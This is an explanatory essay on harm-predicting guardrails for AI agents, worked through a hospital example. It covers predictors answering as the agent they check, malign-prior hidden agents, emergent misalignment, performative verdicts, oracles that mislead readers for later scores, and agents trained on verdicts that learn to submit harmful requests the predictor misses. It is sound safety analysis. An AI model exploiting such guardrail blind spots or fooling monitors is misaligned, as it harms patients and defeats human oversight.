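Suppose the agent is trying to move a heart patient from intensive care to a general ward, and the scaffold sends the predictor the question "Is this transfer harmful?" Patients like this one come to serious harm in 4 percent of such transfers. The request includes a note from the agent that the transfer is safe. Because the agent is trying to free the bed, it would write this note in 99.9 percent of harmless cases and 99 percent of harmful ones.

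As a question about the world, the answer follows from Bayes' rule:

P(harm | agent's note) = (0.04 × 0.99) / (0.04 × 0.99 + 0.96 × 0.999) = 3.97%

The note hardly changes the estimate, since the agent would have written it whether or not the transfer was harmful. Suppose instead that the note came from a nurse with no interest in the bed, who would call 98 percent of harmless transfers safe but only 20 percent of harmful ones. Her note would lower the estimate to 0.84 percent. The predictor must model what each writer wants to weigh the two notes correctly.

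The same question can also be read as a request to predict text. The predictor then estimates how likely the agent would be to describe the transfer as harmful:

P(agent writes "harmful") = 0.04 × 0.01 + 0.96 × 0.001 = 0.14%

This prediction is accurate, but it is about the wrong thing. With a threshold of 1 percent, the guardrail would block the transfer on the first reading and allow it on the second, even though the predictor has the same information about the patient and the agent in both cases.

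An auditor can look for this mistake in past transfers where the agent's note and the outcome disagree. If the predictor's estimates match the notes there, it is probably answering as the agent would. The auditor can also ask the question again without the note. Removing a note that carries almost no information should hardly change the estimate, so a jump from 0.14 percent to 4 percent would reveal the mistake.

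### Language models as simulators

This confusion can arise with ordinary language models because they learn by predicting text, much of it written by people with goals. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed thinking of these models as simulators. On this view, a model is like the laws of physics, which have no goals even though they govern people who do. The characters in the text have goals, and the same model can produce characters whose goals conflict.

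The view explains why a language model can argue for opposite positions on the same day. It also means that even if we find no goal in the model as a whole, a character with a goal may still be producing a particular answer. If the scaffold's question resembles a form that the bed agent usually fills in, the most likely continuation is what the agent would write.

But the term "simulator" describes what training on text encourages, without establishing what happens inside a network. Developers also train most commercial models further, which makes some characters much more likely than others. The view is therefore most useful as a warning about predictors adapted from language models, whose vendors have to establish which character, if any, gives the verdicts.

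### Text that another AI may have written

In 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined what could go wrong if people used a highly capable language model purely as a predictor. They treated its training data as the output of cameras, meaning anything that records data about the world, such as a website. The model predicts what a camera will record next. If the model predicts that an AI will produce that data, an accurate prediction has to imitate the AI, including any attempt to deceive the reader.

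Asking for better answers can make this worse. Suppose AI systems write 20 percent of the safety assessments in the hospital's records, and an AI's assessment is 50 times as likely as a person's to be exceptionally thorough. The odds that an AI wrote a given assessment are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, but for an exceptionally thorough one they rise to 12.5, a probability of about 93 percent. A vendor who prompts an adapted language model for the most thorough assessment possible may therefore get a prediction of what an AI would write. If the hospital's agent wrote most of the AI-written assessments in the records, that prediction will resemble the agent's own assessment.

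An AI author is only a problem if its goals distort what it writes, and many AI systems may write honest assessments. The hospital can also reduce the risk by asking for the probability of an event instead of a document, as long as the predictor has learned to treat the two differently. Hubinger and colleagues also considered a more extreme case, in which the predictor gives weight to the possibility that all its data comes from a simulation run by an AI trying to influence it. This idea comes from an older argument about priors.

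### Strategic agents in a very broad prior

The argument is due to Paul Christiano, one of the authors of the ARC report on latent knowledge. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, set it out in detail. It concerns the Solomonoff prior, an idealised starting point for prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. Each program's weight halves with every additional bit of length:

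P(data) = sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that output the data

This prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so a short program may simulate an entire universe. Intelligent life may evolve in some simple universes. If these beings work out that someone elsewhere is using this prior to make important decisions, they could try to influence those decisions. They would simulate the decision-maker's world, reproduce the data correctly for as long as necessary, and change the output when a decision matters to them. In the hospital example, one of the theories behind the honest posterior would be that agents elsewhere produce the hospital's records and want a particular request approved.

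The argument needs several premises:

- Short programs can produce universes in which intelligent agents evolve.
- Some of these agents want to influence other universes and can predict which decisions will use the prior.
- They have enough computing power to simulate those decisions, and they control a part of their universe that a short program would read as output.
- The complete description of their universe and its output is nearly as short as the best honest explanation of the data.

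The last premise is the most surprising, since simulating our universe inside another one sounds more complicated than describing ours directly. But a direct description also has to specify where in our universe the data come from, which could take many bits. Agents who simulate only important decisions have already narrowed this down. Xu guesses that they might care about only one in a million to one in a billion universes, and one in a thousand decisions. Together, these guesses favor the simulation by a factor of a billion to a trillion, enough to make up for 30 to 40 extra bits.

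The agents' theory doesn't have to be the shortest. Suppose it takes 1,005 bits and the honest theory 1,000, and both fit all the data so far. The agents' theory then has 1/33 of their combined weight, about 3 percent. More data will not reduce this share as long as the agents keep reproducing the records correctly.

### Objections to the malign-prior argument

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because nobody has to write the deception into it. The program contains the rules of a universe, and the strategy comes from agents who evolve there. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, shows how much complexity simple rules can produce. Xu guesses that a version with intelligent life might take about 16 bytes to describe, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The argument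 about length is convincing, but nobody has shown that a particular short program produces such agents.

Different groups of agents might also want different things, so their influences could cancel out. Xu answers that one simple universe might have most of the weight for any given decision. The agents might also decide that simulating other universes isn't worthwhile, though some could have computing power to spare.

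Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, accepts that the argument is not obviously flawed but doubts that all its conditions are met at once. The argument needs intelligent life to evolve fairly early, because specifying a very late moment in a universe's history may take too many bits. That life must also care a great deal about universes it can never visit, and our own universe must be computable, and preferably simple. Even then, the agents' theory would have no large advantage, and it would lose weight each time an expected intervention failed to happen. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

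Supporters of the prior can also cite a mathematical guarantee, but it is weak protection for a hospital. If a 1,000-bit program correctly describes how the data arise, the prior's total expected excess error over all predictions is at most 1,000 bits, so agents who keep interfering will lose their influence. But if the true risk of an action is 4.1 percent, an estimate of 1 percent adds about 0.039 bits of expected error, so the guarantee would permit roughly 25,000 such estimates. The agents could save these errors for the decisions that mattered most to them.

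No real system can use the Solomonoff prior exactly. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that it is not computable and that it depends on the choice of a reference computer, although versions based on different computers converge as data accumulate. A neural network could not simulate a whole universe to find out what its inhabitants want, so it would have to guess by abstract reasoning. This is probably the best reason not to expect the problem in a predictor built soon. It is less reassuring for a far more capable predictor, especially if David Matolcsi is right to argue, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, that the conclusion does not really depend on the Solomonoff prior. Replacing the prior might then not be enough to avoid the problem.

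### The Scientist AI reply

Scientist AI's main defence against answering as a simulated agent is contextualization. The dataset would record only that the bed agent wrote that the transfer is safe. The claim that the transfer is safe is a factual latent variable, a statement about the world whose truth the predictor never observes directly and has to estimate. The guardrail queries the predictor only about such statements. The 0.14 percent in the transfer example would still be a correct answer to a different query, which the guardrail does not use.

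Bengio and colleagues expect training to keep facts and claims apart because facts explain more. The fact that the patient was unstable can explain the nurse's concern, an abnormal blood test and a return to intensive care two days later. The theory that people simply write certain things has to explain each record separately. The 2026 paper treats this advantage as an assumption that developers should check. The advantage is weak if the bed agent writes nearly all the transfer notes and nobody follows up the patients, because "the agent always writes that transfers are safe" then explains almost every record. According to the paper, the predictor should be uncertain when the evidence is this weak, which would usually lead the guardrail to block the transfer.

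Contextualization does not remove the simulated agent. The paper claims that the predictor could in principle still do everything a language model does, by giving the probability of each possible next word. Anyone with access to the predictor could therefore use it to write as the bed agent would. The scaffold has to make sure that such a text never serves as a verdict.

The defence also depends on sorting records correctly into facts and claims. Direct measurements and the outputs of executed programs enter the dataset as facts. Suppose the agent runs a program that prints "risk of harm: 0.1 percent". The printout is a fact, but the risk estimate in it is only a claim. If the software records the estimate as a fact, the agent's claim bypasses the check. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contextualization may make rare errors, and an agent that can write to the hospital's systems may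 have many opportunities to cause them.

The reply to the malign-prior argument has two parts. The first, in Remark 5.24 of the 2026 paper, concerns a predictor that gives a hidden malicious agent more weight than the honest posterior P_n does. The paper counts this among the errors that the limit C_bad × R_shell already covers, so the reply is only as strong as the evidence that both factors are small.

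The second part concerns P_n itself. The 2025 proposal argues that the prior will favour honest theories without hidden agendas. The 2026 paper adds that most causal models do not encode the coordination that a difficult harmful plan would need, so those that do should have little prior probability. This is close to the objection that deception makes a program longer, and Xu's reply that agents could evolve from simple rules that encode no plan applies here too. Like the prior that Xu criticises, the 2026 paper's prior favours short descriptions.

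Scientist AI also differs from a Solomonoff predictor in ways that may help. Wyeth traces part of the problem to the Solomonoff prior giving low probability to the predictor running on a computer. Evidence that it is inside a robot would therefore be improbable under the prior, which can favor strange theories. Scientist AI's causal models explicitly include its own deployed predictions as events in the world. Its data are also statements about the world instead of a stream of bits from one unexplained location, so a theory may gain less by explaining why someone is observing that location. Nobody has worked out whether these differences are enough to defeat the argument.

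### When the honest posterior includes a hidden agent

If P_n itself gives weight to a hidden agent, training the predictor more accurately will only reproduce that weight, and the safety theorem would not reveal the problem because it measures danger by P_n. Bengio and colleagues reply that people could detect a dominant hidden-agent theory by asking the predictor for its explanations. They also argue that the theory would make the guardrail more cautious, because a posterior that gives substantial probability to a malicious agent should also give substantial probability to the harm it would do.

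Whether a hidden-agent theory makes the guardrail more cautious depends on the harm the theory predicts and on the rule the guardrail uses. The earlier change to the scheduling software carried a 4.1 percent risk of serious harm, against 1 percent under the old schedule. With an absolute threshold of 1 percent, a theory that predicts no harm from the change would need about 76 percent of the weight to get it approved, while a theory that predicts certain disaster from any change could block every change with just 1 percent. At these weights, the argument that hidden-agent theories lead to caution is correct.

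The log-odds rule is much easier to influence because it compares the change with the default. Suppose 2 percent of the weight is on a theory in which hidden agents will cause serious harm unless the hospital makes the change:

P(harm | keep the old schedule) = 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 = 2.98%

P(harm | make the change) = 0.98 × 0.041 + 0.02 × 0 = 4.02%

The rise in log-odds falls from 1.44 to 0.31, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 would now approve the change. The theory makes the default look worse without making the change look much better. A theory needs far less weight to have this effect when the catastrophe is rare. If an action raises the risk of disaster from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a theory with a weight of one in ten thousand can cancel the entire rise by predicting disaster if the guardrail blocks the action.

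The threat would show up in the logs as a jump in the default's estimated risk. The hospital should notice the jump for common harms, because 2.98 percent is plainly different from the usual 1 percent. A jump from one in a million to one in ten thousand is harder to judge, because few people have reliable intuitions about such small risks.

If the hospital judges each action by its most pessimistic plausible theory, a hidden-agent theory can't lower the estimated risk as long as an honest theory that predicts the harm remains under consideration. But this protects only the estimate of the action's own risk, so if the hospital subtracts the default's risk from the action's, a threat can work as before.

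These calculations show how little weight such a theory would need to change a verdict, but they are not evidence that a real posterior contains one. The argument that one does is speculative, and the more immediate concern for a hospital is a language model that answers as one of its characters.

### Emergent misalignment and personas

Experiments since 2025 suggest that a small amount of narrow training can change which character a language model presents. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to programming. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, such as harmful advice or claims that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.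 The rate was about 6 percent on a broader set of questions chosen in advance, so the 20 percent figure does not describe the model's usual behaviour. A version of the paper published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50 percent.

In a control experiment, the users asked for insecure code to use in a security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the misalignment almost disappeared, so learning to write insecure code cannot explain the result on its own. A better explanation is that the model learned what kind of assistant would secretly give people dangerous code, and answered other questions as that assistant would.

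Medical data can have the same effect. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and on risky advice about finance and extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. If a vendor trains a predictor on old hospital decisions, and many of them call dangerous treatments safe, the predictor might learn to be wrong about those treatments. It might also learn to answer as someone who does not care about patients, and its estimates could then be too low for unrelated actions as well.

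In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for these characters inside the models and found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on text from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made a model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. Training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. This suggests that the misalignment may be easy to repair, but also that the original character was easy to displace.

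In January 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues examined how open language models represent 275 characters. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual helpful assistant. Pushing a model's internal activity away from that assistant made the model more likely to take on other identities. The researchers found a similar dimension in base models, which have not been trained as assistants. A predictor and an agent with the same base model could therefore have much the same characters available, and similar fine-tuning might select similar ones in both.

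None of these experiments tested a harm predictor. Most examined free-form answers, and a model that returns only a probability may behave differently. The experiments are still direct evidence about the kind of model that a vendor would adapt under LawZero's short-term plan. The vendor should test the predictor on questions far from its training examples and check whether its estimates of harm change when the prompt suggests a different character.

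The experiments are weaker evidence about a Scientist AI trained from scratch. All the tested models had first learned to continue ordinary text in the voice of its writer, so fine-tuning could bring out any of many characters. Contextualized training would instead attribute the insecure code or bad advice to its writer, and a factual question would give the predictor no speaker to imitate. If the design works, training on bad medical advice would teach the predictor which doctors give unreliable advice. Researchers could test this by giving the same bad advice to two small models, one trained on ordinary text and one on contextualized data, and comparing their estimates of harm on unrelated questions.

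## Handling verdicts that change what they predict

A predictor that answers only factual questions can still change the facts with its answers. Researchers call this performative prediction. For example, a guardrail blocks an action when the estimated harm is high, and pharmacists order reserves when they hear that a shortage is likely. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the examples of inflation forecasts, which affect what consumers do, and crime forecasts, which affect where police go.

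### Asking what the action would cause

The scaffold can avoid much of the problem by asking the right question. Suppose it asked "Will a patient come to serious harm?" about the change to the scheduling software, which carries a 4.1 percent risk, and that the old schedule carries a 0.5 percent risk. With a threshold of 1 percent, every answer is wrong. If the predictor returns 4.1 percent, the guardrail blocks the change and the risk is 0.5 percent. If it returns 0.5 percent, the guardrail allows the change and the risk is 4.1 percent. Other combinations of risks give one correct answer or two:

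| Risk if the hospital makes the change | Risk under the old schedule | Correct answers to "Will a patient come to serious harm?" |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 0.5% | None |
| 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 0.5% and 3% |

In the last row, 3 percent is an accurate forecast that keeps the hospital on the more dangerous schedule.

The scaffold should instead ask, "Would a patient come to serious harm if the hospital made this change?" The answer is then the figure in the first column, whatever the guardrail does with it. Hudson explains that a prediction affects the world through people's reaction to it, so a forecast that takes the reaction as given no longer has that effect.

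The predicted number can still affect the outcome when the decision is the same, since nurses may watch patients more closely after an approval at 0.9 percent than after one at 0.1 percent. The prediction may also influence the action itself if the question leaves part of it open. Hudson gives the example of a professor who compares nearby restaurants without saying what he would order, so the forecast can influence his choice of dish. Similarly, if the agent asks only to "adjust the reminders", the estimate may influence which adjustment it makes.

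### Verdicts that stay correct after release

Bengio and colleagues deal with the remaining effects through a consistency condition, Definition 3.41 in their paper:

q = Q(y | x, do(verdict = q))

The scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of the event y, given the context x, if the scaffold released a candidate value q. If the answer is q, the verdict is consistent. Each query has a single answer under the honest posterior, so ambiguity arises only when the scaffold decides which value to release. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the predictor how its answers affect the world by setting up toy situations in which a prediction influences the outcome and adding the results to the dataset.

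Suppose one of the hospital's drug suppliers is closing and the agent proposes buying from the only available replacement. The purchase will go ahead whatever the verdict, but the scaffold shows staff the estimated probability that the hospital will run out of the drug. Any effect of the verdict therefore comes from staff seeing that number.

Suppose the pharmacists order a larger reserve when the estimate is higher, so that the probability of a shortage is 0.3 − 0.5q, falling to zero at q = 0.6. A verdict of 0.3 would be wrong, because the pharmacists' response would cut the risk to 0.15. The only consistent verdict is the solution of

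q = 0.3 − 0.5q

which is 0.2. The scaffold can also find it by feeding each answer back in as the next candidate. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.15, 0.225, 0.1875 and so on, with half the error at each step.

Now suppose the wards hoard the drug if the estimate is one half or more. Hoarding raises the probability of a shortage from 0.05 to 0.9. Both 0.05 and 0.9 are consistent estimates, because each is the correct probability of a shortage once the wards have responded to it.

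If those two values are reversed, no verdict is consistent. This could happen if the wards never hoard, but the pharmacists place an emergency order only when the verdict is at least one half. The probability of a shortage is then 0.9 for verdicts below one half and 0.05 for the rest, so verdicts below one half are always too low and the others are always too high.

The sudden change at one half makes it possible for no prediction to be consistent. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that at least one consistent prediction always exists if the probabilities respond continuously to the forecast. Guardrails have thresholds, so hospitals should expect sudden changes.

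When no verdict is consistent, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold release one that comes close to satisfying the condition. In the emergency-order case this would be a mistake. A verdict of 0.499 leads to a probability of 0.9, a difference of 0.401, while a verdict of 0.5 leads to a probability of 0.05, a difference of 0.45. The scaffold would therefore release 0.499, and the hospital would very probably run out of the drug. The scaffold would do better to give the pharmacists two figures, 90 percent without an emergency order and 5 percent with one, because both stay correct whatever the pharmacists do.

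### Choosing among several consistent verdicts

In the hoarding case, accuracy gives no reason to prefer a verdict of 0.05 to one of 0.9. But over 100 such purchases, the first verdict would lead to about 5 shortages and the second to about 90. Whoever chooses between them is therefore choosing how often shortages occur, and a later comparison of forecasts with outcomes would show no error.

A programmer could make this choice without noticing. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that publishes an AI's estimate of the probability of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes q, the probability becomes

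f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The consistent values are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the software keeps feeding each answer back in, its answers fall toward 0.1 when it starts at 0.55 and rise toward 0.9 when it starts at 0.65. An arbitrary starting value could therefore determine whether the bank survives.

Requirement 5.19 in the paper by Bengio and colleagues is that the scaffold use explicit, audited criteria for every selection it makes outside the predictor, including the choice among consistent verdicts. The criteria may include performance on fixed data, how closely a verdict satisfies the consistency condition, and the predictor's estimates of harm. A scaffold may therefore choose the consistent verdict with the lowest estimated harm, which is 0.05 in the hoarding case.

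The requirement does not rank consistency and low harm, which conflict in the emergency-order case. There, 0.499 is more consistent, but 0.5 leads to less harm. It seems best to use estimated harm only to choose between accurate verdicts. If a scaffold released 0.5 for its useful effect when the resulting risk was 5 percent, it would mislead the staff, who might stop reacting once they noticed.

The scaffold should also look for the consistent verdicts itself, for example by testing every percentage point. If it asked the predictor for just one consistent verdict, a predictor with a harmful policy could return 0.9 without giving a false answer. If the scaffold tests every value, the predictor can hide the safer verdict only by giving a false answer about it.

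The guardrail's log-odds rule provides a second check. If the risk of a shortage is 5 percent without a published estimate, releasing an estimate of 90 percent would raise the log-odds of a shortage by 5.1, and almost any guardrail would withhold that estimate.

The agent may also react to the estimate. Suppose it proposes software that reads the estimate from the log and asks a nurse to confirm each cancelled appointment only if the estimate was below 1 percent. The risk might then be 0.5 percent for estimates below 1 percent and 5 percent otherwise. Either value would be accurate if the predictor gave it, so a scaffold that picks the lower one would approve the software at 0.5 percent. That approval is correct only as long as the agent leaves the confirmation step in place. The hospital can prevent the agent from reacting by hiding the estimate from it and its software. Hiding the estimate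 from staff as well would remove more of its effects, but the pharmacists would lose a useful warning.

### The counterfactual oracle

An older proposal removes the incentive to influence readers by scoring a prediction only when nobody reads it. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke described this "counterfactual oracle" in 2017. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and each episode is one question and its answer. In each episode, a random event with a small probability hides the answer from everyone. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system later scores it against what happened. An oracle that maximises its score in each episode should therefore predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

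In the reserve example, this oracle would return 30 percent, assuming the pharmacists order nothing extra without an estimate. This warning is useful, but it overstates the risk once they have read it. Scientist AI can estimate the same quantity without hiding any answers, because the scaffold can query what would happen if it withheld the verdict.

Hidden answers are also a poor fit for a guardrail, because checking an estimate of an action's harm requires letting the action go ahead while nobody, including the guardrail, uses the estimate. If a hospital with 50,000 requests a year did this for 1 percent of them, 500 actions would go unguarded. About 10 of those would be harmful if 2 percent of requests were harmful. Blocking these requests instead would leave no outcome to score.

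The scheme can also fail if oracles cooperate across episodes. An answer that people read on Monday can change what happens on Tuesday, when the next answer may be hidden and scored. Suppose a misleading answer loses the oracle L points if it is scored, but adds G points to its score on each of the next 100 questions if people read it. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being hidden and scored, the expected loss is 0.01 × L. The expected gain is 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 × G, or 0.99 × G, so the oracle raises its expected total score by misleading people if G is more than about 1/99 of L.

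An oracle that optimizes only its score in the current episode would not pursue this gain. The danger arises if it also optimizes for later scores, or if copies of it follow a policy that benefits them all. Erasing each oracle's memory of earlier questions does not prevent this, because Monday's answer affects later scores through the people who read it. The counterfactual oracle, like Scientist AI, therefore needs assurance that training has not produced a predictor that optimizes for what happens after it answers.

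### Whether scoring rules can keep forecasts honest

Another option is to score every forecast but change the scoring rule. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true belief. This guarantee normally requires that the forecast not affect the outcome. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out.

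The reserve example shows what happens when the assumption fails. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a shortage and 0 otherwise. If the probability of a shortage is f, the expected penalty is

f(1 − q)² + (1 − f)q² = f(1 − 2q) + q²

With f = 0.3 − 0.5q, this becomes 0.3 − 1.1q + 2q², which is lowest at q = 0.275. A forecaster that minimised its penalty would report 27.5 percent, and the actual risk would then be 16.25 percent. The consistent verdict of 20 percent has a higher expected penalty, 0.16 compared with 0.149. Exaggerating lowers the expected penalty because the pharmacists order a larger reserve, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

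The exaggeration also makes a shortage less likely here, but only by coincidence. The rule rewards predictability, so it can favor harmful outcomes such as death, which Hudson notes makes a person much more predictable.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, even when only one consistent prediction exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring report is almost never consistent. They also prove an upper bound on the error. For the quadratic rule and a yes-or-no question, the error is at most the strength of the reaction multiplied by the report's distance from one half. In the reserve example this bound is 0.5 × 0.225 = 0.1125, which equals the error found above.

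This limit is not very reassuring for a guardrail, because most harm estimates are far from one half. Suppose each increase of ten percentage points in the estimate raises the actual risk by only 0.2 points. A forecaster that minimised its quadratic penalty could then report 0.5 percent when the risk was 1.5 percent, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 percent would approve the action.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules under which the best-scoring report is as close as desired to a consistent one, if the strength of the reaction has a known limit. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and only a few cents near one half. If several verdicts are consistent, the forecaster still has a reason to prefer the highest or the lowest. With three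 outcomes, such as no harm, minor harm and serious harm, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero for every reaction of a given strength.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reports a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the paper covers only particular kinds of reaction to a forecast.

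Scientist AI should not have this incentive, because consequence-invariant training never scores the predictor on the results of its released verdicts. But Hudson lists ways a model could learn to influence outcomes without such scores. For example, it might search internally for the answer with the best expected score, or learn from historical data and then apply what it learned differently once its answers have effects.

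### Scoring competing predictors against each other

Asking about each possible action separately gives the forecaster a new incentive to misreport if its score depends on the action that people choose. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, action A succeeds 50 percent of the time and action B 25 percent, and the decision-maker picks whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster gets an average logarithmic score of −0.69, because A is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If it falsely reports 20 percent for A, the decision-maker picks B and its average score rises to −0.56. A hospital predictor scored this way could raise its score by getting good but unpredictable changes blocked.

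Hudson's solution uses two or more predictors and subtracts the average score of the others from each one's own score. If A is hard to predict, every predictor's score drops equally, so none gains by steering the decision toward B. Suppose one of two predictors reports 20 percent for A and the other honestly reports 50 percent. If the decision-maker follows the more favourable forecast and chooses A, the dishonest predictor scores -0.22, whereas an honest report would have scored zero.

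Hudson also tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where predictors could learn to influence the decision. With ordinary scores, the predictors' accuracy across all actions first rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competing scores, accuracy and results both kept improving.

A guardrail differs from this setting in important ways. The strict incentive for honesty applies to the action that people take, so it could discourage a predictor from underestimating the harm of an action that the guardrail allows. The incentive is much weaker for blocked actions, because they never produce an outcome to score. Hudson's main proof also relies on the decision-maker believing the most favourable forecast for each action, whereas a cautious hospital would act on any high estimate of harm. With two predictors, the hospital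 could average the forecasts instead, but this could hide a warning from only one of them. The proofs also assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities.

Scoring predictors against each other works least well when they share a goal. If two predictors both report 0.2 percent for a change that carries a 4.1 percent risk, each scores zero, just as if both had been honest. Either could raise its score by reporting 4.1 percent. But if the agent's plan serves a goal they share, as might happen with two copies from the same base model, a higher score may not be enough to make either report the true risk.

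## Training the agent on verdicts and retraining the predictor on the record

After the hospital has acted on the predictor's verdicts, the agent's vendor may use them to train the agent's next version, and the predictor's vendor may train the next predictor on the outcomes of approved requests. Both kinds of training can look like an improvement each time and still raise the number of missed harms over several versions.

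### Rewarding the agent for approval

Suppose the hospital's agent submits 10,000 requests a month and its vendor releases a new version every month. The agent's reward for a request is the number of hours it saves if the guardrail approves it, and nothing if the guardrail blocks it. In the first month there are three kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Number | Approved | Hours saved if approved | Average reward |
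|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9,000 | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Harmful, and the predictor usually recognises it | 990 | 1% | 2 | 0.02 |
| Harmful, and the predictor usually misjudges it | 10 | 95% | 2 | 1.90 |

The harmful changes save more time because they skip checks. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, m the share of harmful requests that the guardrail approves, and f the share of safe requests that it blocks. Then

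approval rate = (1 − h)(1 − f) + h × m

The agent can raise its approval rate by submitting fewer harmful requests, which lowers h, or by submitting harmful requests that the predictor wrongly approves, which raises m, and the reward is the same either way.

Now suppose the vendor trains each version to imitate the previous version's requests in proportion to the reward they earned. The share of each kind of request is then multiplied by its average reward, and the shares are rescaled to add up to one:

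| Month | Harmful requests | Share of them approved | Harmful changes approved | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 19 | 86% |
| 2 | 45 | 47% | 21 | 95% |
| 3 | 45 | 94% | 42 | 95% |
| 4 | 88 | 95% | 84 | 95% |

Harmful requests fell by 95 percent in a month, so the agent did learn to avoid most harm. But the harmful requests that remained were the ones the predictor misjudges, and these then doubled every month. Someone who watched only the number of blocked requests would miss this and think the training had worked. If the vendor had never retrained the agent, the guardrail would have approved 19 harmful changes every month, fewer than in any later month in the table.

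The ratio of misjudged harmful requests to safe ones grows each month by the factor

(a_B × v_B) / (a_S × v_S) = (0.95 × 2) / (0.95 × 1) = 2

where a is the approval rate, v is the time saved, and B and S stand for the misjudged and the safe requests. The ratio grows whenever this factor is above 1. With these savings, the guardrail would only have to approve more than 47.5 percent of the misjudged requests. Blocking more safe requests makes the growth faster. If the guardrail approved only 70 percent of them, the factor would be 2.7.

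If harmful changes saved no more time than safe ones, the factor would be 1, and approved harmful changes would fall from 19 to about 11 a month and stay there. Training on verdicts can therefore make the hospital safer when harmful changes give the agent no advantage. Real reinforcement learning is more complicated than this imitation rule, but it also reinforces whatever earns more reward.

Penalising blocked requests would not solve the problem, because the guardrail blocks the misjudged requests no more often than the safe ones. Leaving verdicts out of the reward formula would not solve it either. The reward in the example counts only hours saved, but the verdict still affects it because a blocked request saves none. An agent that learns from its results behind a guardrail therefore always trains on verdicts to some extent. Research has found that training models against monitors can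 reduce the misbehaviour a monitor detects while teaching the models to misbehave in ways the monitor misses.

The vendor could instead train the agent in a simulated hospital where every request goes through and harm lowers the reward. This keeps the deployed predictor out of the agent's training, but the simulation has to include the harm, which for the infusion pumps described earlier means a fault that nobody has written down. Using a different predictor during training is easier, but the agent would still learn to exploit any blind spots the two predictors share.

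### Keeping the agent's reasoning out of its reward

OpenAI has a similar rule for an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. When OpenAI published the guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026, its stated practice was not to show the chain of thought to graders, the models that score an agent's work during training. If graders saw it, the agent could get a higher score by making its reasoning look better, and the reasoning would become less useful as a warning.

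The practice has had exceptions. OpenAI reported that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought in some training runs. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

Even if the reasoning is hidden from graders, it may not stay informative. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that reinforcement learning can give a model more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. They expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models become more capable, though they call their measures imperfect.

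For the hospital, the rule would have to go further. If the predictor reads the agent's reasoning before giving a verdict, a reward that depends on approval also rewards reasoning that leads to approval, even if no grader sees that reasoning. The hospital can keep the reasoning out of the predictor's input, and lose a source of evidence, or keep guarded results out of the agent's training.

### Blocked requests have no outcome

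The hospital records that the predictor's vendor collects to train a new version contain outcomes only for requests that earlier versions allowed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it using bail decisions. A court wants to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial, but if a judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have appeared if released. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that would settle their diagnosis.

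Retraining on such records can make a predictor worse. Suppose the agent asks to send 1,000 patients home a day early. For 900 of them the risk of serious harm is 10 percent, and the guardrail blocks the request. The other 100 have a relative who will stay with them, which lowers the risk to 0.5 percent, and the guardrail approves. The record now contains 100 early discharges, most likely with no serious harm. If the vendor leaves the notes about relatives out of the new training data, the next predictor may rate early discharge as safe. The guardrail would then approve all 1,000 requests in the next similar group, and about 90 patients would be seriously harmed.

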